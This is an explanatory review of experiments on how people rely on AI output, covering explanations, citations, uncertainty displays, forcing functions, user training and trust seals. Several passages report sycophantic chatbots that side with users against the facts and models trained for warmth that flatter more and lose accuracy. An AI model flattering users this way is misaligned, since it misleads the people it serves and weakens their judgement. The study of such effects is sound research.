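To assess an explanation, people need some relevant knowledge, though not necessarily enough to produce the answer themselves. Palod and colleagues asked people how well they knew each problem before showing them the AI's answer. People who thought they could solve a problem with more time judged the AI's answer correctly 47% of the time when they saw only the answer, and 64% when they also saw arguments on both sides. People who said they already knew the answer were right 80% of the time without any explanation, and explanations did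 not improve on this. These subgroups are small, but explanations plausibly help most when people can assess an argument they couldn't have come up with. If so, a hospital has more reason to show an AI's reasoning to a doctor who is unsure about a case than to one who has already diagnosed it.

Counter-arguments can make people more cautious without making them more accurate. In one version of their experiment, Bansal and colleagues showed reasons for a second possible answer whenever the AI's confidence fell below a threshold. People then agreed with the AI less often, as the researchers had hoped, but overall accuracy did not improve. On each set of reviews, the AI was right in 18 of the 25 cases below the threshold and wrong in seven. If people simply became more sceptical in all 25, they would reject more correct answers than wrong ones.

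A counter-argument is useful if it is more convincing when the AI is wrong than when it is right. Language models can produce objections to any answer. In an example from Palod and colleagues, the AI had solved a calculus problem correctly, and the case against its answer mostly listed mistakes that someone might have made. A user who took such objections seriously would reject correct answers.

Contradictions are a better sign, because an explanation that contradicts itself must contain a mistake. One of Theta's responses included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but it gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which would make the share roughly half. Readers could spot the problem by comparing the numbers, without knowing any geography. People accepted 69.7% of wrong answers when the explanation contained a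 contradiction and 83.3% when it did not. Only three questions had contradictory explanations, and the researchers had not planned the contradictions, so those questions may have differed from the rest in other ways.

Even so, people accepted about seven in ten of these self-contradictory answers. Kim and colleagues suggest that software could find and highlight contradictions, much as the blue line marked the impossible part of a maze route. Such software would miss some errors, especially false claims that don't contradict each other. Users might then assume that unmarked text was correct, just as Skitka's students missed events that their automated aid did not report.

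## How do citations, warnings and other interface features change reliance?

Besides adding explanations to an AI's answer, designers can link to sources, display a warning, show a confidence score, give the system a friendly manner, or make users commit to their own answer first. Most of these features don't change the AI's answer, so any trust they create comes without extra reliability. They can still be useful if they help users tell correct answers from wrong ones. To find out whether they do, researchers have to measure what people do with a system's output as well as what they say about it.

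### Citations that few people check

Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, asked 303 people to put ten questions of their own to a website that passed the questions to ChatGPT. The answers came with zero, one or five citations, depending on the group. Some people saw relevant citations, and others saw random ones taken from other participants' questions. Everyone rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10.

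People trusted answers more when they had citations, but five citations raised trust no more than one did. Random citations raised trust less than relevant ones, though the researchers report that they still raised it. The citations could not have made the answers more accurate, because the researchers found even the relevant ones by running a web search on ChatGPT's finished answer.

Participants could see a citation's web address by moving the mouse over it, and they did so for 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations, or just under 10%. This figure overstates how much they checked, since looking at an address is not the same as reading the page. When participants looked at an answer's random citations, they rated the answer 7.55 on average, compared with 7.73 for answers without citations, a difference that could be due to chance. A bad citation may therefore stop raising trust once someone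 looks at it, though the people who looked may also have been more doubtful to begin with.

Ding and colleagues measured only attitudes, not whether the answers were correct or whether anyone acted on them. Kim and colleagues did measure acceptance, and found that links to sources led people to accept fewer wrong answers. Citations can therefore reassure people who don't use them as well as inform those who do.

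### Lower trust without a clear change in behaviour

Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026) built *PaperTrail* to make a chatbot's answers about scientific papers easier to check against their sources. It splits an answer into separate claims, links each claim to the evidence in the papers, and lists relevant claims that the answer left out. Twenty-six NASA researchers each edited two AI-written drafts of about 300 words on plans for Mars missions, one with PaperTrail and one with ordinary links to source passages.

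The researchers trusted the language model less with PaperTrail than with the ordinary links (an average of 3.68 versus 4.22 on a scale of 1 to 7), and they found PaperTrail harder to use. But they kept about as much of the AI's text either way. The similarity between the draft and the edited version, where 1 means no changes, averaged 0.75 with PaperTrail and 0.73 without it. Many blamed a lack of time, since the instructions suggested about 20 minutes per task and the system was slow. One participant doubted some of what the AI said but "figured it was close enough to complete the task at hand".

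The similarity score can't show whether PaperTrail helped people find errors, because someone who checks a claim and finds it sound will leave it alone, just like someone who never checked. The study was also too small to rule out a modest change in editing. The results leave out 12 people who finished the study, including some who rushed through without using the tools, as busy employees might.

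A much larger experiment tested warnings about flattery. Earlier research had found that chatbots that take the user's side make people less willing to repair personal conflicts. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot instructed to treat them as being in the right. Some people saw no label. Others saw a banner saying that the chatbot was AI, one adding that it might agree with them even when they were wrong, or one that also mentioned harm to relationships and well-being.

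The plain AI label, which recent legislative proposals have focused on, had no detectable effect on anything the researchers measured. The table shows the effects of the two stronger labels compared with no label, in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Flattery warning | Flattery and harm warning |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the chatbot's morals | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Trust in its performance | −0.11 | −0.11 |
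| Belief that it was objective | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Belief that they were in the right | −0.08 (not significant) | −0.09 (not significant) |
| Intention to repair the conflict | +0.06 (not significant) | −0.01 (not significant) |

The researchers conclude that the labels changed how people saw the chatbot but not how much it influenced them. The evidence for this is mixed. The labels' effect on people's belief that they were in the right was nearly as large as the effect on their trust in the chatbot's performance, although only the effect on trust was statistically significant. The researchers had decided in advance to call a label ineffective only if the data ruled out an improvement of 0.15 standard deviations, but for belief in being right, an improvement of about 0.2 remained plausible with either of the stronger labels. The conclusion is firmer for people's intention to repair the conflict,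 which the strongest label could plausibly have improved by at most 0.09. All the effects, including those on trust, were small.

### What a trust survey would miss

Suppose a company surveyed users' trust before and after adding these features to its chatbot. Trust would probably rise with citations, even if they had nothing to do with the answers. It would fall with PaperTrail or a flattery warning, and the company might conclude that its users had become more careful. But the NASA researchers kept as much of the AI's text as before, and the people who saw warnings were not clearly less convinced that they were in the right. An assurance program relying on this survey would choose random citations if it aimed to raise trust, or the warning if it took falling trust as a sign of caution, but the survey would not show whether users accepted fewer errors in either case.

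Trust surveys may be better for comparing people who use the same interface. With ordinary source links, NASA researchers who trusted the language model more also changed less of its text (a correlation of 0.57), so a survey could help a program decide whose work to check first. With PaperTrail, the correlation was only 0.06. Both figures are imprecise because they come from 26 people, but they suggest that a program can't assume trust will still predict reliance after the interface is redesigned.

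### Showing uncertainty

Users' behaviour can also change while their stated confidence in the AI stays the same. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people eight hard medical questions each, along with a language model's answers, half of which were wrong. One group saw only the answers. The others also saw an uncertainty score for the whole answer, a diagram with a score for each step of the reasoning, or red shading on the answer's less probable words. Everyone could follow links or search the web before deciding.

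People who saw shaded words accepted 73% of the answers, compared with 67% for people who saw no uncertainty information. Acceptance rose by about six points for both correct answers (from 82.7% to 88.6%) and wrong ones (from 51.7% to 57.3%), so the shading did not help people tell them apart. People who saw scores for each reasoning step did not accept more answers, but they checked less. They clicked on links for 32% of questions instead of 56%, and searched the web for 25% instead of 34%.

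Average confidence in the AI's answers was between 3.4 and 3.6 on a scale of 1 to 5 in all four groups, with no significant differences. A survey of confidence would not have detected the extra agreement or the loss of checking. Neither change had a detectable effect on accuracy, which was between 62% and 66% in every group.

One likely reason the displays didn't help is that language models often express high confidence in wrong answers. The shading can also miss errors because a model can give a high probability to every word of a false statement. Villavicencio and colleagues deliberately used scores from common methods instead of selecting good ones, so better scores might have helped.

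Even accurate confidence scores may not improve decisions. In earlier research cited by Palod and colleagues, scores brought people's trust closer to the AI's accuracy, but their decisions did not improve because they couldn't tell which answers with the same score were wrong. Suppose a tool is right on 60% of the cases it marks as doubtful. If a doctor would be right on 70% of those cases by herself, she should ignore the tool's answers. If she would be right on only 55%, she should accept them, and the score helps only if she can consult a colleague or order another test.

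The wording of uncertainty may matter as much as the amount of detail. In an experiment that Villavicencio and colleagues describe, people relied less on wrong answers that began "I'm not sure, but...", while an impersonal statement of uncertainty was less effective. *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) reports that first-person uncertainty in an AI search engine lowered both people's stated trust and their agreement with its answers. First-person uncertainty is one of the few features that clearly changed both attitudes and behaviour.

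### Warm and human-like assistants

Designers can make a chatbot seem more human without making people think it is more capable. *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025) reports an international experiment in which 2,400 people rated a chatbot with a human-like design and a sociable manner as more human-like, but not more intelligent or competent. Writing style seems to affect how human a chatbot appears more than its name or picture does. In *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception* (2026), a chatbot with a human name and photo seemed less human when it wrote in a machine-like style than when it wrote like a person.

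Older research suggests that human-like and conversational designs encourage reliance. *Personality over Precision* (2025) cites studies in which people forgave the errors of human-like chatbots more readily, and in which conversational explanations raised both trust and acceptance of incorrect output.

Yazan and colleagues found no such effect in a recent experiment. They asked 407 people whether to approve a budget that experts had recommended to cover the risks of a fictional city's planned flood barrier. An assistant based on GPT-5.4 then argued against the experts. It was warm with some people, using praise and emojis. With others it explained its points in terms of their job or hobbies, and with the rest it did both or neither.

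In every group, most people who had first approved the budget rejected it after talking to the assistant. Warmth and tailoring had no detectable effect on these decisions. The plain assistant lowered people's confidence in the experts the most. Adding either warmth or tailoring weakened this effect, but adding both restored it. People who trusted the assistant more were more likely to follow it, but neither feature worked by raising trust. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about AI trusted the assistant's competence less but relied on it more.

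The budget question had no right answer, so the experiment can't show whether people accepted more errors. It suggests that a plain, fluent argument is enough to change many people's minds when they know little about a subject. If so, removing the emojis would do little to protect them.

Yazan and colleagues cite research showing that training a language model to sound warm can make it less accurate and more likely to flatter users. If users also prefer the warmer model, they will trust it more even though it is less reliable.

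### Making people think first

Some features are designed to change behaviour directly. A cognitive forcing function interrupts users before they can accept an AI's answer, for example by making them wait for it or answer the question themselves first. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) applied this idea, which came from medicine and other safety-critical work, to AI advice. Participants looked at pictures of meals and chose which ingredient to replace, and with what, to reduce carbohydrates while keeping the flavour. A simulated AI made suggestions and correctly identified the main source of carbohydrates 75% of the time.

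The table shows how well the 199 participants identified that ingredient.

| Condition | Right, all cases | Right when the AI was wrong | Followed the AI when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% | n/a |
| AI with explanations | 56% | 8% | 64% |
| AI with forcing functions | 57% | 27% | 48% |

Forcing functions cut acceptance of wrong suggestions by 16 points, but people still did much worse on these cases than people who had no AI. Overall accuracy hardly changed because people also made less use of correct suggestions, as Vasconcelos and colleagues point out. The published averages imply that when the suggestion was correct, people were right about 72% of the time with explanations and about 67% with forcing functions. By this rough estimate, people got better at telling correct suggestions from wrong ones, since acceptance of wrong suggestions fell about three times as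 much as acceptance of correct ones. The improvement didn't show in overall accuracy because the AI was right three times as often as it was wrong.

Participants rated the system as more complex with forcing functions (2.95 on a scale of 1 to 5) than without them (2.64). They also trusted it slightly less and were slightly less willing to use it often, but these differences were not statistically significant. People who trusted the AI more tended to follow more of its wrong suggestions. A program that chose between the two designs based on user ratings would therefore have had a slight reason to choose the one that led users to accept more errors.

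Newer tests have had mixed results. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review AI plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained planted errors. Before giving feedback, some people had to identify the assumptions behind the AI's plan, some had to consider what would happen if a step changed, some did both, and a control group did neither.

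People who looked for assumptions missed the fewest errors and people who considered changes missed the most, but people found considering changes more helpful. Neither group's rate of missed errors differed significantly from the control group's. After adjusting for differences between people and tasks, the researchers found that those who looked for assumptions were less likely than the control group to give accurate feedback, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's conclusion that looking for assumptions works best. Only 45 people in the group that looked for assumptions completed the study, compared with 60 in the control group, so some of the less patient participants may have dropped out.

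*AI Watchdog* (2026) tested three forcing methods with 373 people judging psychiatric patients' risk of violence. None reduced the bias that AI recommendations introduced, and they did particularly badly with people who don't enjoy effortful thinking. But the review *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* concludes that forcing and deliberation can help people rely on AI appropriately. Forcing probably helps most when people know enough to reach a good answer once they stop to think, and it won't help those who have no way of judging the advice.

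### A short reminder and two more demanding designs

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) compared three features on the same tasks. It asked 400 people to answer two LSAT logic questions and estimate the number of objects in two pictures. People answered first, then saw advice from GPT-4o and could change their answer. Good and bad advice were about equally common on the logic questions. Some people saw the advice with a reminder to verify it, some saw its less probable words highlighted, and some saw only the argument and had to work out the final answer themselves.

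The reminder did best on the logic questions. People who saw it switched to advice that differed from their first answer 71% of the time when the advice was right and 44% when it was wrong. For people with ordinary advice, the rates were 66% and 56%. The two more demanding designs reduced switching to correct advice as well as to wrong advice.

The reminder produced no clear improvement on the picture task, and its result on the logic questions was only just statistically significant in a study that made many comparisons. The researchers also warn that people may learn to ignore a message they see with every answer, so any benefit may not last. People spent about as long on the advice with the reminder as without it, whereas working out the missing answer nearly doubled the relative time people spent on the advice in the picture task. All three features made the advice seem less helpful,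 and highlighting also made it seem less accurate.

### Which features improve discrimination?

The next table shows how much each feature changed acceptance of correct and wrong output, in percentage points. In the LSAT rows, acceptance means switching to advice that differed from a person's first answer.

| Feature | Correct acceptance | Wrong acceptance | Distance between them |
|---|---|---|---|
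| Reminder to verify, LSAT (*To Rely or Not to Rely?*) | +5 | −12 | +17 |
| Links to sources (Kim and colleagues) | +6 | −10 | +16 |
| Forcing functions (Buçinca and colleagues) | about −5 | −16 | about +11 |
| Answer withheld, LSAT (*To Rely or Not to Rely?*) | −8 | −19 | +11 |
| Less probable words highlighted, LSAT (*To Rely or Not to Rely?*) | −14 | −18 | +4 |
| Less probable words shaded, medical questions (Villavicencio and colleagues) | +6 | +6 | 0 |
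| One uncertainty score, medical questions (Villavicencio and colleagues) | −6 | +3 | −10 |

Only the reminder and the links to sources changed both rates in the right direction. Highlighting improbable words mostly changed overall acceptance, lowering it in the experiment with logic questions and raising it in the one with medical questions. People answered the logic questions before they saw any advice, so they may have been more inclined to treat the highlighting as a reason to keep their own answer. People who couldn't answer a medical question may have found the unhighlighted words reassuring. The single uncertainty score seems to have made people worse at telling correct advice from incorrect advice, but that difference could be due to chance.

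The most promising recent design lets people inspect how an AI reached a particular figure. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) presents a chatbot that answers questions about records of customer visits to an online shop. If it reports that 31.3% of users abandoned their purchases, a user can hover over the number to see which visits the chatbot counted and how it calculated the percentage. In two experiments with online workers, this display made correct claims seem more accurate than they did with no explanation. It also made incorrect claims seem less accurate than they did with no explanation or with the underlying computer code.

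PaperTrail also linked claims to evidence, but its users had to compare prose with passages from technical papers. A wrong filter in a calculation is much quicker to spot. If a user asks about mobile customers and the panel shows that the chatbot counted everyone, she can see the mistake without redoing the analysis. The maze routes that Vasconcelos and colleagues tested worked for a similar reason.

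Helping users tell right advice from wrong doesn't always improve their decisions overall. If forcing functions had the same effects with other tools as they did in the meal experiment, they would raise accuracy only with tools that were right less than about 79% of the time. With a tool that was right 95% of the time, users would lose about 48 right answers per 1,000 uses and gain about 10. A hospital with such a tool might still want doctors to give their own answer before seeing the tool's when a missed error could kill a patient, but it would do better not to require this in routine cases.

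## Does training users improve their judgement of AI output?

Employers can also try to improve users' judgement directly through training, which can take very different forms. A hospital might show doctors how to use a diagnostic tool, including how to phrase a question. It might teach AI literacy, meaning how such systems work, what they do well and how they fail. Or it might have doctors practise catching real errors and then tell them which ones they missed. Lessons in using the tool could make doctors rely on it more without improving their judgement, while lessons about its failures could make them reject more of its output, whether right or wrong. Practice at catching errors is the closest of the three to what doctors have to do at work.

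### Wrong advice after 20 hours of training

The trial cited most often on this question, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025), did not test the effect of training, because all its participants had been trained. They were 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI literacy training on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. The researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases for a randomly chosen half of the physicians.

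Physicians given error-free AI recommendations scored 84.9% on average, and those given flawed ones scored 73.3%. The score gave credit for evidence and next steps as well as for the diagnosis, according to the study's registration, *Trust or Verify?* (AEA RCT Registry, 2025). After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points on the full score and 18 on the leading diagnosis alone.

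These averages appear to include the three cases with sound advice. If the physicians did equally well on those, the planted errors lowered their scores by about 28 points on each of the other three. NEJM Clinician, which summarises medical research for doctors, reports that only about 70% of the physicians consulted ChatGPT, so the drop among those who read a wrong recommendation was probably larger.

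All 44 physicians had taken the course, so the trial shows that wrong advice still does harm after training, but not whether training reduces that harm. The course prevented more than half of the harm if untrained physicians would have lost 30 points, and none of it if they would have lost the same 14 points as the trained ones.

*Can AI Make Physicians Better at Diagnosis?* (2026), a talk announcement from the Saudi university KAUST, describes the 14 points as a drop "relative to unassisted physicians", but the comparison group had ChatGPT too. It also credits an AI literacy course with raising diagnostic accuracy by 27.5 points in an earlier trial by the same team, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*. But all 58 physicians in that trial had taken the course, according to LUMS, the Lahore university where the team is based. Those who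 could use GPT-4o scored 71% and those with ordinary online resources scored 43%, so the difference measures how much the AI helped trained doctors.

Cusacovich and colleagues suggest that AI may help doctors more when the doctors also receive training. They contrast the Pakistani result with an American trial, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), in which GPT-4 made almost no difference. Training might explain why the results differ, but the American doctors scored 74% without AI, so they also had less room to improve.

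Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu raised a different objection to the trial with planted errors, arguing that its result reflects the effect of inaccurate information in general. They may well be right, since Gaube and colleagues found that wrong advice misled physicians about equally whether it was labelled as coming from an AI or a radiologist. To test this, researchers would have to give some doctors the same mistakes in a colleague's note. The tool's mistakes are just as harmful to patients either way, but the explanation affects what a course should teach. Doctors who are too ready to believe any confident source need practice in checking advice more than they need lectures on language models.

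Even after training, doctors can benefit from help with individual cases. In the team's follow-up trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 AI-trained physicians worked on six cases, again with errors in the AI advice for three. Half saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test, plus an accuracy rating and a traffic light for each recommendation, which the researchers derived from three other language models. These physicians scored 7.6 points higher than the rest (plausible range 1.4 to 13.9). The result doesn't show how much of the difference came from the general accuracy figure and how much from the traffic light, or whether doctors rejected more wrong advice or accepted more right advice.

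### Short lessons about how AI fails

*Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations* (Puppart and Aru, 2025) describes a small Estonian experiment that compared trained and untrained users. Puppart and Aru randomly assigned 36 students in their last year of school to read either a brief general introduction to ChatGPT or a text that also explained how it works, where it goes wrong and how to use it wisely, with screenshots of its mistakes. The second text took about four minutes to read. The students then worked on eight mathematics puzzles with ChatGPT's suggestions, half of which were wrong.

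| Text | Correct acceptance | Wrong acceptance | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| General introduction | 80.9% | 55.9% | 25 points |
| With AI literacy lesson | 63.2% | 48.7% | 14 points |

The lesson made students reject correct suggestions far more often, and the small fall in how often they accepted wrong ones could easily be due to chance. If acceptance changed by the same amounts with a tool that was right 90% of the time, users would reject about 160 more correct suggestions and about seven more wrong ones for every 1,000 suggestions the tool made.

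Puppart and Aru doubt that the lesson simply put students off ChatGPT, because a general aversion should also have reduced acceptance of wrong suggestions. Their data don't rule out such an aversion. With so few students, the change in acceptance of wrong suggestions could plausibly have been anything from a fall of about 27 points to a rise of about 13, a range that includes the 18-point fall in acceptance of correct suggestions.

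Students who read the longer text felt better informed about how ChatGPT works and how to use it wisely, but the lesson couldn't teach them the mathematics. When students in either group rejected a wrong suggestion, they chose the right answer only 32% of the time from four options that always included it, compared with 25% for guessing. Knowing the subject helps, but the protection is far from complete. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), experienced tutors judged teaching decisions with the help of AI labels. When the label was wrong, they were wrong 66% of the time, compared with 75.5% for people recruited online.

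Other short lessons have done better. Puppart and Aru describe a 2021 experiment by Chiang and Yin in which people overrelied on an AI less often after reading a short warning that an AI's performance drops on unfamiliar kinds of data. They also report that a five-minute text by Morrill and Noetel reduced both overreliance and underreliance. Both experiments used simulated AI systems, and users may find a chatbot's fluent arguments harder to judge.

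Unlike Chiang and Yin's warning, a general call for scepticism doesn't tell people when to be careful. *Do warnings help with detecting incorrect advice from AI?*, from the German research centre TRR 318, describes two experiments by Tobias Peters and Ingrid Scharlau in which people classified images with AI advice that grew worse over time. Urging people to distrust the advice did not improve their performance and tended to worsen it.

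### Practice with a machine that fails

The clearest evidence for error practice comes from work on industrial automation. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, trained 24 engineering students to supervise a simulated spacecraft's life-support system. An automated aid raised an alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and recommended a repair. The researchers warned all the students that the aid could fail and told them to cross-check it. For half of the students, the aid also missed two of ten faults during training. An experimenter then told these students how well they had done at detecting faults.

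In the test that followed, the aid handled nine faults correctly and then missed one. Of the students who had only heard the warning, 80% failed to notice the missed fault in time, compared with 18% of those who had seen the aid miss faults before. The students with that experience had also been checking the system more often, about 19 times a minute instead of 14.

Three faults later the aid missed another, and the groups then differed little (22% and 18%). By that point the students in the warned group had also experienced a real failure. The practice had protected people from the first failure, which may be the one that causes harm in a hospital or a power station.

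The protection did not extend to wrong diagnoses. When the aid gave one at the end of the test, 74% of students carried out the wrong repair, with almost no difference between the groups. An earlier experiment by Manzey and colleagues found the reverse. Students who had seen false diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more thoroughly, but they monitored the system no more closely when no alarm was showing. Bahner and colleagues conclude that training should include failures of every function the machine performs. For a radiology tool, that would mean showing doctors tumours it missed as well as harmless spots it marked.

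A fifth of the students who carried out the wrong repair had looked at all the information they needed to tell that it was wrong. They needed practice in interpreting what they saw, with someone to explain their mistakes, because more checking would not have helped them.

Two years later Manzey and Raja Parasuraman reviewed the field in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*. They concluded that automation bias affects novices and experts alike and "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". This is compatible with the more encouraging spacecraft results if "prevented" means eliminated. Even among students who had practised with failures, nearly one in five missed each silent fault.

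### Practice with language models

In earlier studies, researchers taught users about an AI's strengths and weaknesses. This made people more accurate at classifying images with an image-recognition system, but not at answering exam questions with a language model. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, suspected that accuracy was the wrong measure, because someone may know that the AI will get a question wrong without knowing the answer. They gave 20 people the same exam questions before and after a lesson on where the AI fails, and asked whether they would use the AI for each one. After the lesson, 18 of the 20 were better at predicting its failures.

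There was no untrained group for comparison, so some of the improvement may have come from seeing the questions twice. People also misapplied what they had learned. Their success at predicting failures rose from 13% to 87% on questions about global facts but fell from 64% to 12% on moral scenarios, apparently because they matched the questions to descriptions that did not fit.

As models improve, there may be fewer patterns in their errors to teach users. Stringham and colleagues sorted school mathematics problems by topic and looked for topics on which a model was wrong at least a third of the time. GPT-3.5-turbo had five such topics, which contained 38% of its errors. The newer GPT-4o had one, which contained 11%, so teaching users about that topic would not prepare them for the other 89% of its errors.

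Teaching people to question each answer avoids this problem, because the habit doesn't depend on a list of topics. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) ran a two-hour workshop at a French school for pupils aged 13 to 15. The pupils learned why language models make mistakes, then predicted whether a prompt would produce a good answer, tried it, judged the result and revised the prompt. Two days later, 76 of them and 40 pupils who had not attended used a chatbot to work on six science problems. The researchers suggested a prompt for each problem, but half of the prompts left out important information, making a poor answer likely.

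| Measure | No workshop | Workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted an incomplete prompt | 66.7% | 51.5% |
| Asked a follow-up question after accepting one | 27.9% | 59.2% |
| Average final score (out of 20) | 10.3 | 11.4 |

Pupils who had attended the workshop also judged the chatbot's answers more accurately, and they accepted complete prompts almost as often as the others did (74% and 79%). Unlike the Estonian students, they had become more selective. However, the researchers assigned whole classes according to the timetable and did not measure the pupils' ability in science beforehand. Another 27 pupils attended the workshop but missed the test. The better scores may therefore partly reflect existing differences between the groups tested.

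Training people to use a chatbot can also improve its output. Chatbots tend to go along with a user's mistakes, so a user who states a wrong view may get worse advice. Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene found in *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (2026) that training in prompting and AI literacy reduced how often a chatbot repeated users' incorrect rankings back to them, though users' errors still affected its answers. To the extent that such training works, it makes the chatbot more reliable on the tasks people use it for, which justifies some extra reliance. But users may still not notice the errors that remain.

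### Does AI literacy make people overconfident?

People who know more about AI may become too sure of themselves. In *Sure Enough to Share?* (2026), people who reported higher AI literacy were better at telling AI-generated videos from real ones, but also overestimated their ability more. Neuroscience News' *When Using AI, Users Fall for the Dunning-Kruger Trap in Reverse* reports that nearly everyone using ChatGPT overestimated how well they had done, especially the AI-literate.

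Neither finding shows that lessons cause overconfidence, because confident people may rate themselves highly on AI literacy as well as on everything else. Experiments with lessons found weaker signs of overconfidence. The Estonian students who read the longer text were no more confident in their answers than the others. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), people who played the part of a language model in training rated their AI literacy higher than a control group did, but they did not rate themselves higher on recognising when an AI was trying to persuade them.

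Overconfidence can also lead people to use AI too little. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes an experiment by He, Kuiper and Gadiraju in which 249 people worked with AI advice, and those who overestimated their own competence tended to reject advice they should have taken. A course that boosts confidence could lead a doctor to dismiss a correct suggestion because she overrates her own diagnosis, or to accept the tool's errors because she overrates her ability to check it.

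It is also unclear whether knowing about AI makes people rely on it more. Puppart and Aru cite a study in which clinicians who said they were "not at all familiar" with machine learning were seven times as likely to choose a treatment that matched the AI's recommendation as those who were extremely familiar with it. But in the flood-barrier experiment by Yazan and colleagues, people who considered themselves knowledgeable about AI relied on the assistant more.

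### How long do the effects last?

None of these experiments found a lesson that raised correct acceptance and left wrong acceptance unchanged. The nearest candidate is the large gain among trained physicians in Pakistan, but that came from access to the AI. The best evidence that training lowers acceptance of a machine's mistakes comes from the spacecraft students who had practised with missed alarms. Researchers tested those students on the day of their training and the French pupils two days after theirs. Neither study shows what remains of the training after several months, which an employer who trains staff once a year would need to know.

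Ordinary use won't necessarily maintain the skill. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) followed people for four weeks as they judged news items with and without a chatbot. They did much better with its help, but their accuracy without it declined. They were practising agreement with a helpful adviser, as most employees do with a tool that is usually right.

Failures seem to affect people's behaviour more than trouble-free experience does. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey found this in *Misuse of automation*, where they varied how long people worked with an aid before it failed and whether they had seen it fail before. A reliable tool rarely fails, so its users may need to practise on planted errors from time to time, though how often is unknown.

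## Does a certificate show that an AI system is reliable?

A hospital that can't train its doctors to catch every error may prefer to buy a tool that an outside assessor has certified. The certificate is evidence of reliability only if reliable tools are more likely to be certified than unreliable ones. That condition can fail even when the assessor is honest and rejects many bad products.

### When a certificate carries information

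Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, derived this condition from Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a belief in the light of new evidence. Let t mean that a product is trustworthy and s that it carries a seal. A buyer who sees the seal should change her estimate from P(t), the share of all products that are trustworthy, to

P(t | s) = P(s | t) · P(t) / [P(s | t) · P(t) + P(s | not t) · P(not t)]

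The new estimate is higher than the old one only if trustworthy products get the seal more often than untrustworthy ones, that is, if P(s | t) is greater than P(s | not t). If half of each group has the seal, seeing it should not change a buyer's estimate. If untrustworthy products have it more often, she should trust a product less when she sees it.

A product gets a voluntary seal only if its provider applies and the assessor passes it. Suppose 1,000 diagnostic tools are on sale, of which 800 are reliable and 200 are not. Providers of reliable tools can win customers with their results, so only 30% of them apply for a seal. Providers of unreliable tools have more to gain from one, and 60% of them apply. The assessor passes 90% of the reliable tools she examines. The table shows what happens under three arrangements.

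| Arrangement | Unreliable tools among the certified | Unreliable tools among the uncertified |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary, half of unreliable applicants pass | 60 of 276 (22%) | 140 of 724 (19%) |
| Voluntary, a tenth of unreliable applicants pass | 12 of 228 (5%) | 188 of 772 (24%) |
| Compulsory for all, half of unreliable tools pass | 100 of 820 (12%) | 100 of 180 (56%) |

In the first arrangement, the assessor is much better than chance at spotting unreliable tools, but a hospital would still be slightly better off buying a tool without the seal. Stricter checks solve this problem. Requiring every provider to apply also solves it, even if the assessor gets no better at her job.

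Assessors may have little reason to be strict if providers pay for their own assessments and choose who does them. Providers can then pick the most lenient assessor, and an assessor who fails many applicants will lose business. Edelman also cites a theoretical result that a certifier generally prefers to reveal only whether a product meets a minimum standard, not how far the product exceeds it.

### The web privacy seals

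Edelman tested the condition on two American seals that websites displayed to reassure visitors, the TRUSTe seal and BBBOnLine's privacy seal. He compared their membership lists with data from a company called SiteAdvisor. Its software gave websites single-use email addresses to measure how much junk mail followed, and installed the sites' downloads to check for spyware. His sample was roughly the half-million sites most popular with users of a large American internet provider.

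| Seal | Untrustworthy sites with the seal | Untrustworthy sites without it |
|---|---|---|
| TRUSTe | 50 of 924 (5.4%) | 13,148 of 528,457 (2.5%) |
| BBBOnLine privacy seal | 3 of 287 (1.0%) | 13,196 of 529,094 (2.5%) |

TRUSTe had certified about 17 of every 10,000 trustworthy sites and 38 of every 10,000 untrustworthy ones, so its seal was a reason for caution. Sites with seals may do worse on SiteAdvisor's tests because they tend to be more complex and so have more ways to fail. When Edelman looked only at sites with sign-up forms or downloads, the association between having a seal and being untrustworthy was weaker but still statistically significant.

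Edelman blamed TRUSTe's weak checks. TRUSTe relied mostly on applicants' descriptions of their own practices and on complaints from users. It had reportedly revoked only two certificates in ten years, and it concluded that none of the 3,416 complaints it had received since January 2003 required a member to change anything.

TRUSTe (2006) rejected the findings of an early version of the study. It said that 12% of applicants failed to earn the seal and that every successful applicant had to make changes first. It also said that SiteAdvisor was no authority on privacy and sometimes wrongly rated sites as untrustworthy. Edelman had named four disreputable members, and TRUSTe replied that two had since left the program and that it had listed a third by mistake. In *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness*, Edelman answered that one of the departed members had held its seal for at least 13 months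 and the other for at least eight, and that some mistaken listings had stayed up for at least 17 months.

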